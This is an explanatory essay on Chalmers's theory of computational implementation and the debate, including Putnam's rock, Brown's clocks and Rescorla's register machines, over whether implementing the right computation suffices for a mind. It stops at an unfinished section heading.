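# David Chalmers's "The Varieties of Computation: A Reply" and the debate over whether computation suffices for a mind

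## The 1993 paper and its twelve commentaries

In *The Varieties of Computation* (2012), the philosopher David Chalmers answers twelve commentaries on his theory of computation and the mind. A computation in the mathematical sense is abstract, like the number seven. So are programs and Turing machines, Alan Turing's idealised devices that read and write symbols on a tape. Brains and laptops are physical, so Chalmers wanted to say exactly when a physical thing runs an abstract computation, and then to argue that anything running the right one would have a mind. The philosopher John Searle, who rejects that conclusion, named it "strong artificial intelligence".

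In 1992 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad ran an e-mail discussion titled "What is Computation?". Chalmers wrote his paper the next year and put it on his website, where people read and cited it for almost two decades before a journal printed it as Chalmers (2012), *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. One part came out much earlier as Chalmers (1994), *On implementing a computation*, which gave the account of how physical systems run computations and only sketched the argument about minds. That short article appeared in an issue of the journal *Minds and Machines* on the same question, "What is Computation?", directly after Harnad (1994), *Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation*, whose subtitle adds that cognition isn't.

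The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini later organised a symposium on the long paper in the *Journal of Cognitive Science*, across issues 12:4, 13:1 and 13:2. The Brains Blog's announcement, *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (June 2012), lists four submitted commentaries and eight invited by the journal. Chalmers changed the 1993 text only by adding a footnote, and put his second thoughts in the reply.

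### Implementation

Implementation is the relation between an abstract computation and a physical system that runs it. For Chalmers, a system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. The formal structure is a set of rules about which state follows which, and the causal structure is which physical states cause which others. To mirror the rules, the physical states must fall into groups, one for each formal state. Whenever the rules lead from one formal state to another, a physical state in the first one's group must cause a physical state in the second one's group.

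An exact definition needs a particular kind of computation, and Chalmers begins with the simplest. A finite-state automaton (FSA) is an abstract machine whose internal state at each moment is a single label with no parts. Its specification lists the possible inputs, internal states and outputs, together with rules of the form (S, I) → (S′, O′): in state S with input I, go to state S′ and give output O′. A physical system P implements an FSA M if there is a mapping f, from the internal states, inputs and outputs of P to those of M, that makes the following true for every rule of M:

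> If P is in a state s with f(s) = S and gets an input i with f(i) = I, then P reliably goes to a state s′ with f(s′) = S′ and gives an output o′ with f(o′) = O′.

For a bedside lamp with a push-button, the automaton has two states (ON and OFF), two inputs (PRESS and NO PRESS) and two outputs (LIGHT and DARK). A press switches the state, and no press leaves it unchanged. The lamp has an enormous number of exact physical states, specified down to the position of each atom in the switch. The mapping f sends all those with the contact closed to ON and all those with it open to OFF.

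The definition requires an object to satisfy even the rules that never come into play. Suppose nobody touches the lamp all night. It still implements the automaton, because it would have lit up if somebody had pressed the button. A cardboard model of the lamp has the same history that night, unpressed and dark, but does not implement the automaton. This requirement is Chalmers's first defence against triviality arguments, which are meant to show that on a given definition almost any object implements almost any computation.

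An FSA is a poor description of most computers, and of brains, because their states have parts. Chalmers therefore moves to the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), an abstract machine whose internal state is a list of substates [S1, S2, S3, ...]. Each substate has a finite number of possible values and its own rule, which determines its new value from the entire old list and the input. Inputs and outputs can be lists too. The definition of implementation is the same as for an FSA, except that the physical system must also be divisible into components, one for each substate. There must be a mapping from the states of those components to the formal substates such that the system reliably makes every transition the rules prescribe.

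A two-part machine can serve as the small worked example that the paper lacks. Its parts, S1 and S2, are each either 0 or 1, and it has no inputs or outputs. At each step, S1 takes the old value of S2, and S2 takes the opposite of the old value of S1.

| Old state (S1, S2) | New S1 = old S2 | New S2 = NOT old S1 | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 01 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
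| 10 | 0 | 0 | 00 |

The machine cycles through the states 00, 01, 11 and 10, then returns to 00. Two electrical relays can implement it if the wiring sets the first relay to the second's previous state and the second to the opposite of the first's previous state.

If we ignore the parts and give each whole state a single label, we get an FSA in which A goes to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. Many more things implement this FSA, including a pointer that clicks a quarter-turn round a dial every second. One could try to make the pointer implement the two-part machine as well, by letting top, right, bottom and left stand for 00, 01, 11 and 10. S1 is then 1 whenever the pointer is at the bottom or the left, and S2 is 1 whenever it is at the right or the bottom. This mapping satisfies every line of the table, but there is only one pointer, and the two "parts" are just two ways of sorting its positions.

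Chalmers rules this out by requiring each item on the list to correspond to an independent element of the physical system. He suggests that the natural way to ensure this is to give each item its own physical region, though he allows that there may be others. The relays meet the requirement, but the pointer does not. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, shows that the pointer trick works for any CSA. Without some condition of independence, anything that implements the single-label version of a CSA also implements the CSA, so the structure that distinguishes the two formalisms adds no constraint on what counts as an implementation.

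The advantage of CSAs is that a physical system must meet stricter conditions to implement one. Finite CSAs have no more computing power than FSAs, since for each there is an FSA with the same input-output behaviour. CSAs are also convenient because Chalmers can redescribe other formalisms as special cases of them. For a Turing machine, the list contains the state of the reading head and, for each square of the tape, the symbol on it and a marker for whether the head is there. A physical system implements the Turing machine when it implements the corresponding CSA.

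On this account, one object implements many computations at once. The relays implement the two-part machine, the four-label FSA, and the one-state FSA, which everything implements. Chalmers accepts all this. An observer may choose which computation to talk about, but Chalmers holds that whether the object implements it is an objective matter.

### The two theses

Chalmers uses the definition to support two claims. The first, computational sufficiency, is that implementing the right computation is enough for having a mind, and for having a wide variety of particular mental properties. The second, computational explanation, is that computation provides a general framework for explaining cognition and behaviour.

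Everything implements some computation, including stomachs, so the mere fact that brains do is of no interest. Chalmers's answer depends on what the computation is responsible for. A workstation could implement whatever computation a stomach implements without digesting anything, so the computation is not what makes the process digestion. He claims that minds are different because a system has a mind in virtue of implementing a certain computation, and any other system that implemented it would have one too.

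Chalmers calls the combination of the two theses minimal computationalism. It does not require the brain to resemble a Turing machine or to be a computer, which in his usage would have to be programmable. Nor does it require thought to consist in following rules or manipulating meaningful symbols. He regards these as bold empirical hypotheses and suspects that they are all false. The relevant computation might describe the brain only at the level of interactions between single neurons.

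The 2011 footnote adjusts both theses. "Suffices" now means that the laws of nature guarantee a mind wherever the right computation runs. This is compatible with Chalmers's argument, in his later work on consciousness, that a system with the same organization but no experience is metaphysically possible. He also offers several qualified readings of the thesis about computational explanation. His argument most directly supports the reading that whatever in cognition and behaviour has a mechanistic explanation also has a computational one. This claim is much weaker than it first sounds, because he doubts that computation alone can explain what mental states represent.

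### From causal topology to a mind

Defenders of computational sufficiency usually appealed to behaviour. They argued that every implementation of a given program behaves in a certain way, and that the right behaviour, as in the Turing test, shows that a mind is present. Chalmers thinks this argument is weak. A giant lookup table, with a stored response for every possible conversation, might behave correctly and have no mind. Even if the right behaviour were enough for having a mind, two systems could behave alike and differ in their particular mental states. Chalmers finds a tighter link between computation and mind in a system's internal workings.

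The causal topology of a system is the pattern of causal interaction among its parts, regardless of what the parts are made of or how the causal links work. The two relays have the same causal topology as a pair of water valves in which the first copies the second and the second reverses the first. A system has causal topologies at several levels of detail, and the level that matters here is one fine enough to determine behaviour. In the brain, that is probably the level of neurons or something coarser.

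An organizational invariant is a property that any two systems with the same causal topology share, so no change that preserves the topology can remove it. The changes Chalmers lists are moving the system, stretching it, replacing small parts with others that do the same local job (a silicon chip for a neuron, say), and replacing the links between parts with others that keep the same dependencies. In the two-part machine, returning to the starting state after four steps is an organizational invariant, but running on electricity isn't.

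Most properties fail the test. Flying fails because an aeroplane on the ground can have the same causal topology as one in the air. Digestion fails too. If someone replaced the parts of a digestive system bit by bit with pieces of metal that interact in the same pattern, at some point the system would stop breaking down food and extracting energy. Digestion depends on a particular chemistry, which causal topology does not include.

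With these concepts in hand the argument for computational sufficiency is short.

1. Mental properties are organizational invariants, apart from any contribution that the environment makes.
2. For any causal topology there is a CSA that specifies it, and every system that implements the CSA has that topology.
3. So there is a CSA that specifies the causal topology of a human brain, and anything that implements it shares the brain's mental properties, again apart from the environment's contribution.

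The exception for the environment covers states such as knowledge. A person who knows that it is raining no longer knows it once the rain stops, whatever happens in the brain. Chalmers claims only that the right computation contributes as much to such states as a brain would.

The second premise follows almost directly from the definitions. A CSA specifies a division into parts, a range of states for each part and a pattern of dependence among those states, which is what Chalmers means by a causal topology. The premise also requires each part to have only finitely many states that make a difference to the others. He thinks this is likely in a biological system, where background noise would swamp very small differences. Because the premise relies on the definitions, any fault in the definition of implementation is also a fault in the argument. If systems that lack the brain's causal organization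 satisfy that definition, the conclusion attributes minds to them too.

Most of the philosophical difficulty lies in the first premise, which Chalmers had already called the trickier part of the argument in the 1994 article. He takes some mental properties, such as learning and perceiving, to consist in playing a certain causal role. Their invariance follows quickly, because systems with the same pattern of interactions have states that play the same roles. Conscious experience is harder, because he denies that having an experience is simply a matter of playing a role. He relies instead on a thought experiment in which silicon gradually replaces neurons.

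The conclusion is that some computation suffices for a mind, without specifying which. It does not imply that a program has a mind merely because it converses like a person, since the program's causal topology may be quite unlike a brain's.

### The commentators and the reply

The commentaries that The Brains Blog lists fall roughly into three groups, according to the part of this structure they address. Curtis Brown, Colin Klein, Marcin Miłkowski, Matthias Scheutz, Mark Sprevak and Brandon Towl ask whether Chalmers has defined implementation correctly and whether CSAs are the right formalism. Frances Egan, Gerard O'Brien and Michael Rescorla press him on whether computation involves representation and on what computational theories explain. Harnad, twenty years after his e-mail discussion, joins J. Brendan Ritchie and Oron Shagrir in asking whether implementing a computation could be enough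 for a mind. The groups overlap, since Ritchie's title names both implementation and sufficiency, and an objection to the definition often becomes an objection to the thesis about minds.

In a note at the head of the 1993 paper, Chalmers wrote that he was still largely sympathetic to its views "in broad outline if not in every detail". He takes the same position in the reply, defending the general account without committing himself to the details of the 1993 definitions. He has also become a pluralist about computation, meaning he thinks several notions of it are useful.

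The pluralism of "The Varieties of Computation" is a real change of tone. In 1993 Chalmers granted that the dispute over whether computation requires representation was partly about words, but he also wrote that the requirement had "no basis in computational theory". As a pluralist, he can accept a representational notion of computation alongside the purely causal one and ask which of them a given thesis needs. Some critics therefore have more to prove. Showing that another notion of computation is legitimate, or even that cognitive scientists often use it, no longer counts against Chalmers unless the causal notion also fails for the purpose he uses it for.

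## When does a physical system implement a computation?

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton (FSA). If he was right, a rock implements every FSA that a brain implements, and computational sufficiency implies that the rock has a mind. Searle argued less formally for much the same conclusion. He claimed that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them almost certainly has the structure of the word processor WordStar. Putnam's argument is harder to dismiss because he specifies the required pattern and Searle does not.

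### Putnam's rock

Putnam's proof assumes that no ordinary object is ever in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it slightly. He considers an object, such as a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07. He calls the set of exact states it passes through in the first minute s1, the set for the second minute s2, and so on up to s7. Since no state recurs, no state belongs to two sets. To show that the rock runs an FSA that alternates between A and B, Putnam defines A as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B as "s2, s4 or s6". Over the seven minutes the rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the FSA's rules require. The same method works for any FSA without inputs.

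One could object that these groupings are artificial, but Chalmers set that objection aside in his 1996 article on rocks because he saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states to base it on. He thought the distinction had to be objective if having a mind is to be an objective matter. He relied instead on the requirement that excluded the cardboard lamp: the rules must also hold in cases that never occur, however the system might get into them.

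The rock fails this test in two ways. First, its transitions were not reliable, because a passing lorry at 12:03 might have shaken it out of the listed states. Putnam's argument that each state determines the next also relies on the conditions around the rock during the later minute, which might have been different. Second, Putnam's mapping covers only a single run of the machine. If the FSA has further rules taking C to D and D to E, which the run never reached, the mapping assigns no physical states to C, D or E.

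### A clock and a dial

In the 1993 paper, Chalmers wrote that the demand for reliable transitions "does all the work" against Searle, though he added in a note that Putnam's argument could be repaired for FSAs without inputs. The 1996 article makes this repair, which requires an object containing a clock, which goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays in whatever position someone sets it to.

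Suppose an FSA has four rules: A goes to B, B to A, C to D, and D to C. An object with a ticking clock and a dial fixed at position 1 can implement it. A stands for "dial at 1, clock on an odd tick" and B for "dial at 1, clock on an even tick". C and D stand for odd and even ticks with the dial at 2. The object never enters C, but if it had been in C, it would have gone to D, because the clock would have advanced and the dial would have stayed at 2. All four rules therefore hold, including the two for transitions that never occur. With enough dial positions, this method works for any FSA without inputs. Most objects contain something that can serve as a clock and a dial, and one can always add a wristwatch, as Sprevak (2012) points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*.

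Chalmers accepted the result and concluded that FSAs without inputs are the wrong machines for describing minds. Each of their states has one successor, so they consist of a few unbranching paths that end in loops. A videotape of somebody's life also follows a single path, but unlike the tape, the person would have acted differently if something else had happened.

A machine with inputs can go from the same state to different next states, depending on the input. A clock that runs through one fixed sequence of states cannot imitate this. Chalmers thought at the time that even finite-state automata with inputs were too easy to implement, for a reason he later withdrew. He therefore relied on combinatorial-state automata, whose implementations must have separate parts that interact as the rules prescribe.

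In the 1993 paper, Chalmers estimates how demanding this is. A CSA with 1,000 parts, each with 10 possible values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, and its rules assign each state one of those 10¹⁰⁰⁰ states as its successor. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would satisfy all these rules at less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

The number offers less protection against Putnam's argument than it seems to. An FSA with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ single-label states and no inputs has just as many rules, each with just as many possible successors, yet a clock and a dial with enough positions would implement it. The odds assume that physical states are chosen at random, but Putnam chooses them to satisfy the rules. Any protection that CSAs offer must therefore come from the independence of their parts.

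### Clocks in every part

In 1996 Chalmers thought he could show that tricks like Putnam's were physically unworkable for CSAs. Each part would have to carry a record of the earlier states of all the parts, so that its state would determine the right value under the mapping. With three parts, the records triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer than at the start, so no such system could exist for more than a moment. Chalmers admitted that his definition wrongly counts such a system as an implementation, and suggested that it might need an extra clause requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition.

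Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, argues that finite CSAs without inputs have trivial implementations after all. His construction puts a clock in every part, and nothing in it grows. The two-part machine from the previous section, in which part 1 copies part 2 and part 2 reverses part 1, is small enough to show how this works, though it isn't Brown's own example. Each part gets a clock that repeats after four ticks. At ticks 1 to 4, part 1 reads 0, 0, 1, 1 and part 2 reads 0, 1, 1, 0.

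| Clock positions | Machine reads | Next positions | Machine then reads | Rules demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 00 | 2 and 2 | 01 | 01 |
| 2 and 2 | 01 | 3 and 3 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 and 3 | 11 | 4 and 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 and 4 | 10 | 1 and 1 | 00 | 00 |
| 1 and 3 | 01 | 2 and 4 | 00 | 11 |

As long as the clocks agree, their states change as the machine's rules require, even though neither clock affects the other. The last row shows a case where they disagree. Clocks at 1 and 3 give the state 01, which changes to 00 when it should change to 11. Of the sixteen possible pairs of positions, only the four in which the clocks agree give the right result. The rules must hold however the system gets into a state, so the clocks do not implement the machine.

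Brown blocks this answer by making it physically impossible for the clocks to disagree. The twelve bad pairs are then impossible too, so the mapping satisfies the definition. The clocks also occupy separate regions of space, so the spatial condition does not exclude them.

Chalmers replies that something must keep the clocks together, and that whatever does so could fail. If a rod connects them, the rod could snap, and the clocks could then stand at 1 and 3. But the same objection applies to genuine implementations. If the wire between the two relays that implement the machine properly were cut, they would break the rules too. To count the relays as an implementation, the definition needs a clause such as "under normal background conditions". But an unbroken rod is arguably a normal background condition, in which case the clocks would count as well.

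The relays still differ from the linked clocks because, while they are in working order, someone can flip the first without changing the second, and the machine will go on to do what the rules demand. Nobody can move one clock without moving the other while the rod is in working order. Chalmers's 1996 article already says that the parts of a CSA's state must be "independently variable". If the definition required this of the physical parts while the machine is working normally, it would exclude the linked clocks and keep the relays. But the definition spells out only the condition about separate regions, which is too weak to exclude the clocks.

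### Outputs

Chalmers has a second defence for machines with outputs. Suppose the two-part machine must also light a lamp whenever part 1 is 1. The definition requires the machine's internal state to cause the light. If some other mechanism lights the lamp at the right moments, the clocks' states only coincide with the light rather than cause it. Somebody could move both clocks forward by two ticks without affecting the lamp.

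A clock could cause the light if it had a cam that closed the lamp's contact at ticks 3 and 4. But few objects contain such a mechanism, so the result would then apply to few objects. The reply refutes the claim that combinatorial-state automata (CSAs) with outputs are trivial to implement, but it doesn't affect Brown's construction for CSAs without inputs or outputs.

In 1996 Chalmers suggested that a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) without inputs or outputs could describe the mind of a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed. He can give up that suggestion because he had another answer to the same case. Such a person still has inputs if we count stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex, and the brain would respond if it were stimulated.

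A critic can also choose the outputs to suit the argument. If we count "clock 1 at tick 3 or 4" as the output, the clock produces the right output without a lamp. Chalmers answers that outputs must be physically natural states, which rules out such invented outputs. He had declined to use this kind of distinction against Putnam in 1996. It is easier to defend for outputs than for internal states, since we usually have independent reasons for counting something, such as a key press or an arm movement, as an output. But Chalmers still has to say what makes an output natural, and the answer must be objective if whether a system has a mind depends on it.

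### The argument that Chalmers withdrew

In the 2012 reply, Chalmers admits that one of his arguments in the 1996 article, about finite-state automata (FSAs) with inputs and outputs, was wrong. Putnam had conceded that a rock does not implement these FSAs, because it lacks the right behaviour, but he claimed that anything with the right behaviour implements every FSA that would produce it. Two systems that behave alike would then implement the same computations, however different their internal structure, and a computational theory of mind would reduce to behaviourism.

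Chalmers had answered that a clock does not respond to inputs, but he then repaired Putnam's argument himself. He replaced the clock with an input memory, a component that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. Because each state records the whole input history, it can be mapped to the formal state the FSA would have reached after those inputs. Chalmers concluded that any system with the right behaviour, an input memory and a dial implements every FSA with that behaviour. If the FSAs a system implements determined its mental states, two people who behave alike would be mentally alike as long as each carried a video camera (as the input memory) and a dial.

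The mistake lies in the outputs, as the bedside lamp from the previous section shows. Suppose a notebook beside the lamp records each press of the button, and the mapping uses the notebook instead of the switch. An empty page counts as OFF and a page with one mark as ON. Under the rules, a press in state ON turns the lamp off. But if somebody adds a mark by hand while the lamp is dark, the notebook is in state ON, and the next press turns the lamp on. The notebook normally matches the lamp's behaviour but does not cause it. The 1996 article requires the rules to hold however the system gets into a state, so by its own standard the notebook does not implement the FSA.

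The correction strengthens the case against triviality, because FSAs with inputs and outputs are harder to implement than Chalmers had said. But it does not distinguish two FSAs he had compared, one that always outputs zero and one that tests whether a number is prime and then outputs zero whatever the answer. Since every output is zero, an idle record can never be followed by a wrong output. Telling the two apart would require a stricter condition on causes.

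It also doesn't make FSAs a good basis for a theory of mind. A separate argument in the same article uses a standard theorem that any two FSAs with the same behaviour implement a common, simpler FSA that also has that behaviour. If the simplest machine that produces the behaviour is the one that matters for the mind, then behaviour determines everything about the mind after all. Chalmers would still have to reject that principle or rely on machines with parts.

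### Scheutz, Sprevak and the spatial condition

Matthias Scheutz's commentary also relies on clocks, which raises the same two questions of whether the clocks could disagree and whether they cause the outputs. In *When Physical Systems Realize Functions*, Scheutz (1999) had already argued that no account that pairs physical states with formal states can overcome Putnam's theorem. He proposed replacing implementation with a different relation, the realisation of a function, which he developed from physical theories.

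Sprevak distinguishes weak inputs and outputs, which need only some mapping to the formal ones, from strong ones, which must be of a particular physical type, such as key presses and written text for a word processor. He divides an object into neighbouring regions and treats the borders between them as weak inputs and outputs. By Putnam's argument each region implements any FSA, so Sprevak concludes that the regions together implement any CSA. He says that extending the result to cases that do not occur is not hard, but he does not do it. The extension is difficult because two regions with a clock each would go wrong in the same way as the two clocks at 1 and 3. To avoid this, each region must either register what the other is doing, which brings back the growing records, or have a link to the other like Brown's.

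Sprevak argues that even with strong outputs, a system with the right behaviour implements every FSA with that behaviour. This is Putnam's claim again, and Sprevak supports it partly with the input-memory argument, which Chalmers has now withdrawn. Sprevak also cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who reaches a similar result from weaker assumptions, so the withdrawal does not settle the matter.

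Sprevak is plainly right that a genuine implementation does not require separate regions. A machine could store the values of different parts as radio signals of different frequencies in the same place. Early computers stored data as pulses travelling through a tube of mercury, where only their timing distinguished one item from another. Modern computers move data between memory locations during a computation and use pointers to keep track of it.

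Chalmers concedes that the spatial condition excludes some genuine implementations. He had raised the case of pointers himself in 1996 and suggested treating it in two stages, in which the computer implements a more complex combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) in the ordinary way and that CSA is related to the original one purely mathematically. The concession does little harm to computational sufficiency, since an overly strict definition only makes the thesis cover fewer systems, but it weakens the definition as a general account of implementation. Sprevak thinks the missing condition must concern what the parts represent, which Chalmers wants to keep out of the definition.

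### If everything computes something

A definition that withstood all these arguments would still imply that every physical object implements some computation, a view called limited pancomputationalism. Brandon Towl objects that a pool table would then compute, since some automaton describes the lawful motion of its balls. Piccinini has also long opposed this view. The triviality arguments lead to unlimited pancomputationalism, the much stronger claim that every object implements every computation.

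Chalmers accepts the limited claim because computational sufficiency depends on which computation a system implements, and the pool table does not implement a CSA with the causal topology of a brain. Towl and Piccinini have a better case if they want an account of why a laptop is a computing device and a pool table is not. Chalmers's definition does not make that distinction, and his argument about minds does not depend on it.

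Anderson and Piccinini do try to draw it in their book *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). Their central requirement is that the physical states carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the formal states they stand for. Consider an FSA in which A and B both lead to C. Once the machine is in C, the formal state doesn't show whether it came from A or B. In a clock-and-dial version, the dial still shows where the run began, so the physical state carries too much information.

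Kersten (2026), reviewing Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation*, reports that they use this requirement against a construction inspired by Chalmers's. They class the construction as only a "weak" computational description because it meets their conditions on states and transitions but not their condition on information. They conclude that their account rules out limited as well as unlimited pancomputationalism.

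How well the requirement handles Brown's clocks depends on whether we apply it to the whole machine or to each part separately. In the two-part example, each overall state of the machine corresponds to exactly one position of the linked clocks, so there is no surplus information at that level. The surplus appears only when we consider the parts separately. We can work out the values of both parts from the position of clock 1, but we can't work out the value of part 2 from the formal value 0 in part 1.

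In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel (2024) finds no clear winner among seven kinds of constraint that philosophers have proposed as remedies, including causal, representational, information-theoretic and naturalness constraints. He suggests that we can live with unlimited pancomputationalism, and compares computation to counting. A pile of cards is fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count decks, and with enough ingenuity we could find a way of counting that gives almost any number. Counting is still not trivial, because a question about how many there are comes with a way of counting. Similarly, he argues, a system implements a computation only relative to a way of labelling its states, and scientists can have good reasons to prefer one labelling to another.

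This may be all a working scientist needs, but it would not help Chalmers. If a rock implements a brain's CSA under some labelling, then computational sufficiency implies that the rock has a mind, unless Chalmers specifies which labellings count. A scientist's reasons for preferring one labelling cannot settle whether the rock is conscious.

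## Does computation involve representation, and what does it explain?

One way to keep rocks from implementing a brain's CSA would be to count only labellings on which a system's states represent something. A rock's states stand for nothing, so it would not compute at all. This proposal draws on the semantic conception of computation, the view that some or all computations are defined partly by what their states represent. Chalmers instead takes a computation to consist of formal states and rules for moving between them. A rule that takes 01 to 11 is the same rule whether 01 stands for the number one, a position in chess or nothing.

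His reason is that many philosophers hope computation will help explain representation, such as how a brain can have states that are about rain or chess. If a system had to represent things before it could compute, that explanation would be circular. Coelho Mollo later defended the same order of explanation in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*. The semantic conception still has supporters, though. Shagrir argues for a version of it in his book *The Nature of Physical Computation*, while observing that many philosophers have settled on the mechanistic account. Piccinini developed that account, which identifies computers by what their mechanisms have the function of doing, without mentioning representation.

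Ritchie and Towl raise a different question, whether computations are abstract objects or concrete processes. Chalmers calls this dispute verbal. We can use the word "computation" for the program or for the running of it, and either way we need to know how the two are related.

### Engineers and their devices

O'Brien (2011), in *Defending the semantic conception of computation in cognitive science*, traces the disagreement to two historical traditions within computer science, each with its own conception of computation. As Chalmers reports the argument, O'Brien appeals to an engineering tradition centred on representation and contrasts it with the purely formal conception.

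A slide rule shows why someone might find this view attractive. Each number sits at a distance from the start of the scale proportional to its logarithm. Laying one length after another adds the logarithms, which multiplies the numbers. Someone who knew how the strips slide, but not what the distances stand for, could not explain why the device works for multiplication.

Chalmers's pluralism allows the engineers' notion of computation. But using that notion as the foundation of cognitive science would leave representation unexplained. The slide rule doesn't provide an explanation, because its makers and users decide what the marks mean, and a theory of the mind cannot assume a reader inside the head. O'Brien needs a kind of representation that doesn't depend on a reader, and he must explain it without relying on computation.

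### Rescorla's register machines

Michael Rescorla argues that some computations require representation. He draws on the way computer scientists describe their machines. A register machine is an idealised computer with a fixed set of registers, each of which stores a number. One textbook example finds greatest common divisors with three registers, a, b and t. If b holds zero, the machine stops and the answer is in a. Otherwise it puts the remainder of a divided by b into t, copies b into a and t into b, and starts again. These instructions concern numbers, not the marks we use to write them. Rescorla concludes that a physical system can follow them only if its registers represent numbers.

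In a later paper, *A Theory of Computational Implementation* (2014), Rescorla imagines two machines with identical internal physical properties. One belongs to a society that writes numbers in base 10 and the other to a society that uses base 13. Each machine has "115" in register a and "20" in register b, and writes "15" in register t.

| | Base-10 society | Base-13 society |
|---|---|---|
| "115" means | 115 | 187 |
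| "20" means | 20 | 26 |
| "15" means | 15 | 18 |
| Correct remainder | 15 | 5 |

If they keep running, both machines stop with "5" in register a. Five is the greatest common divisor of 115 and 20, the numbers the base-10 machine represents, but the other machine represents 187 and 26, which have no common divisor except 1. The machines have the same causal topology, yet on Rescorla's view only the base-10 machine implements the textbook one.

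One could reply that both machines implement a computation on numerals and that the numbers are our interpretation. Rescorla thinks accepting this would mean rewriting much of computer science. The instruction "add 1" applies to any notation, but "replace each decimal numeral with the next one" applies only to decimals, so the two are different.

Rescorla does not hold that every computation involves representation. He describes an automaton for a two-storey lift, with states such as "door closed, on the first floor" and four buttons. An architect orders a lift that implements it. The engineer, who has read philosophers like Chalmers, delivers a box that never moves. The box contains a red light that is on whenever the automaton would be on the first floor and off whenever it would be on the second. The architect fires the engineer, even though the box has the right causal pattern. A lift's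 states need not represent anything, but the automaton still specifies more than a causal pattern, because it requires something that goes up and down.

Chalmers objects that Rescorla's approach leaves implementation unexplained. If a machine is defined as having registers that represent numbers, we still need to know what makes a physical system satisfy that definition. He also objects that the approach makes computational sufficiency trivially true. Rescorla points out that the states in an automaton's definition can be anything we like, including being on the first floor. But then they can also include being in pain. Any system that implemented such an automaton and was in that state would be in pain by definition, and we would learn nothing about how computation produces a mind.

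Rescorla's 2014 theory partly answers the objection about implementation. On this theory, a physical system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes it. To make this precise, Rescorla converts a model into four items: a set of states S, a set of inputs I, a function δ that gives the next state for each state and input, and, where the model has one, a starting state s₀. The description is accurate if the system can be in every state in S and receive every input in I, would go to δ(s, i) if it received input i in state s, and normally starts in s₀. An inspector could check whether the lift meets these conditions.

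Rescorla does not explain how a model comes to specify those four items. He leaves that to scientific practice and common sense, and he denies that we should expect more. He argues that nobody can define "virus" or "force" in wholly independent terms either, and that biology and physics manage without such definitions. He adds that Chalmers's account has a similar gap, since Chalmers translates Turing machines and programs into CSAs without saying what makes a translation correct.

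This last point is fair for Pascal programs, but it does not affect the argument about minds, in which one writes a CSA directly from the causal topology of a brain, with no program to translate. Rescorla's theory also has a gap, and it is a more serious one for anyone who wants a foundation for the mind. His conditions for the divisor machine require a register to be capable of representing the number 20, but he does not specify what that takes. His theory is a good account of what computer scientists mean when they describe machines in terms of numbers, but it does not undermine Chalmers's reason for wanting a notion of computation that does not presuppose representation.

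### Egan and Klein on functions

Egan (2012), in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, also starts from scientific practice, but finds mathematics there rather than representation. She argues that cognitive scientists typically give function-theoretic explanations, which explain a cognitive capacity by the mathematical function that the system computes. Her leading example is the vision scientist David Marr's theory of how we detect edges. According to Marr, the early visual system computes

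> ∇²(G ∗ I)

where I is the intensity of light at each point of the retina, G ∗ I is the same image after a slight blur, and ∇² measures how the rate of change in brightness itself changes from point to point. Suppose a row of the blurred image has the intensities 10, 10, 12, 18, 20, 20. For each of the four inner points, add its two neighbours and subtract twice its own value. The results are 2, 4, −4 and −2. The sign changes between 12 and 18, which is where the edge lies.

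Egan gives similar examples. In one theory of reaching, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. In a theory of navigation, the Tunisian desert ant computes the direction and distance of its nest from wherever it has wandered. None of these theories describes a CSA, and Egan thinks that translating them into CSAs would add structure the theories lack.

She uses the same approach to defend such explanations against Putnam and Searle. A scientist begins with a creature that can see or add, and asks how it does so. Nobody has evidence that a rock can do either. The creature's other neural processes must also be able to use the result of the computation, and they respond to fairly large physical changes, not to odd groupings of quantum states. This defends the explanations well but, like Curtis-Trudel's comparison with counting, it does not defend computational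 sufficiency.

Chalmers replies that Egan's account leaves out algorithms. Two calculators can compute the same function with different algorithms, one multiplying by repeated addition and the other looking up the answer in a table. If computations were simply functions, computational sufficiency would become a form of behaviourism. A giant lookup table would then have the same mind as a person who gave the same responses.

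This shows that Egan's notion cannot support computational sufficiency. But she proposed it as an account of explanation, and she allows that a theory may go on to suggest an algorithm. Her notion also doesn't lead to behaviourism if a theory assigns a function to each of many connected mechanisms in the brain, because two systems could then behave alike but contain different mechanisms. Egan has since developed her position in the book *Deflating Mental Representation*, where she is a realist about the physical vehicles of representation but not about their content. Shagrir replies in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that computation and content may be more closely connected than she allows.

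Klein (2012), in *Two Paradigms for Individuating Implementations*, takes a position between Egan's and Chalmers's. His model is functional programming, which builds programs out of functions applied to the results of other functions. To evaluate (2 + 3) × (4 + 1), a computer might add the left pair first, the right pair first, or both at once. Klein objects that on Chalmers's account these must be different computations, since a CSA fixes which actions happen and in what order. On the functional view they can be the same computation. This view still distinguishes more computations than Egan's does, since it separates calculating 25 this way from looking it up. Klein suggests that it may suit the brain better.

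Whether it suits the mind depends on whether the order of such steps ever affects the mind. Chalmers does not have to decide this, because if the order is irrelevant, his combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) contains more detail than a mind requires, and implementing it would still be enough for a mind.

### Are combinatorial-state automata general enough?

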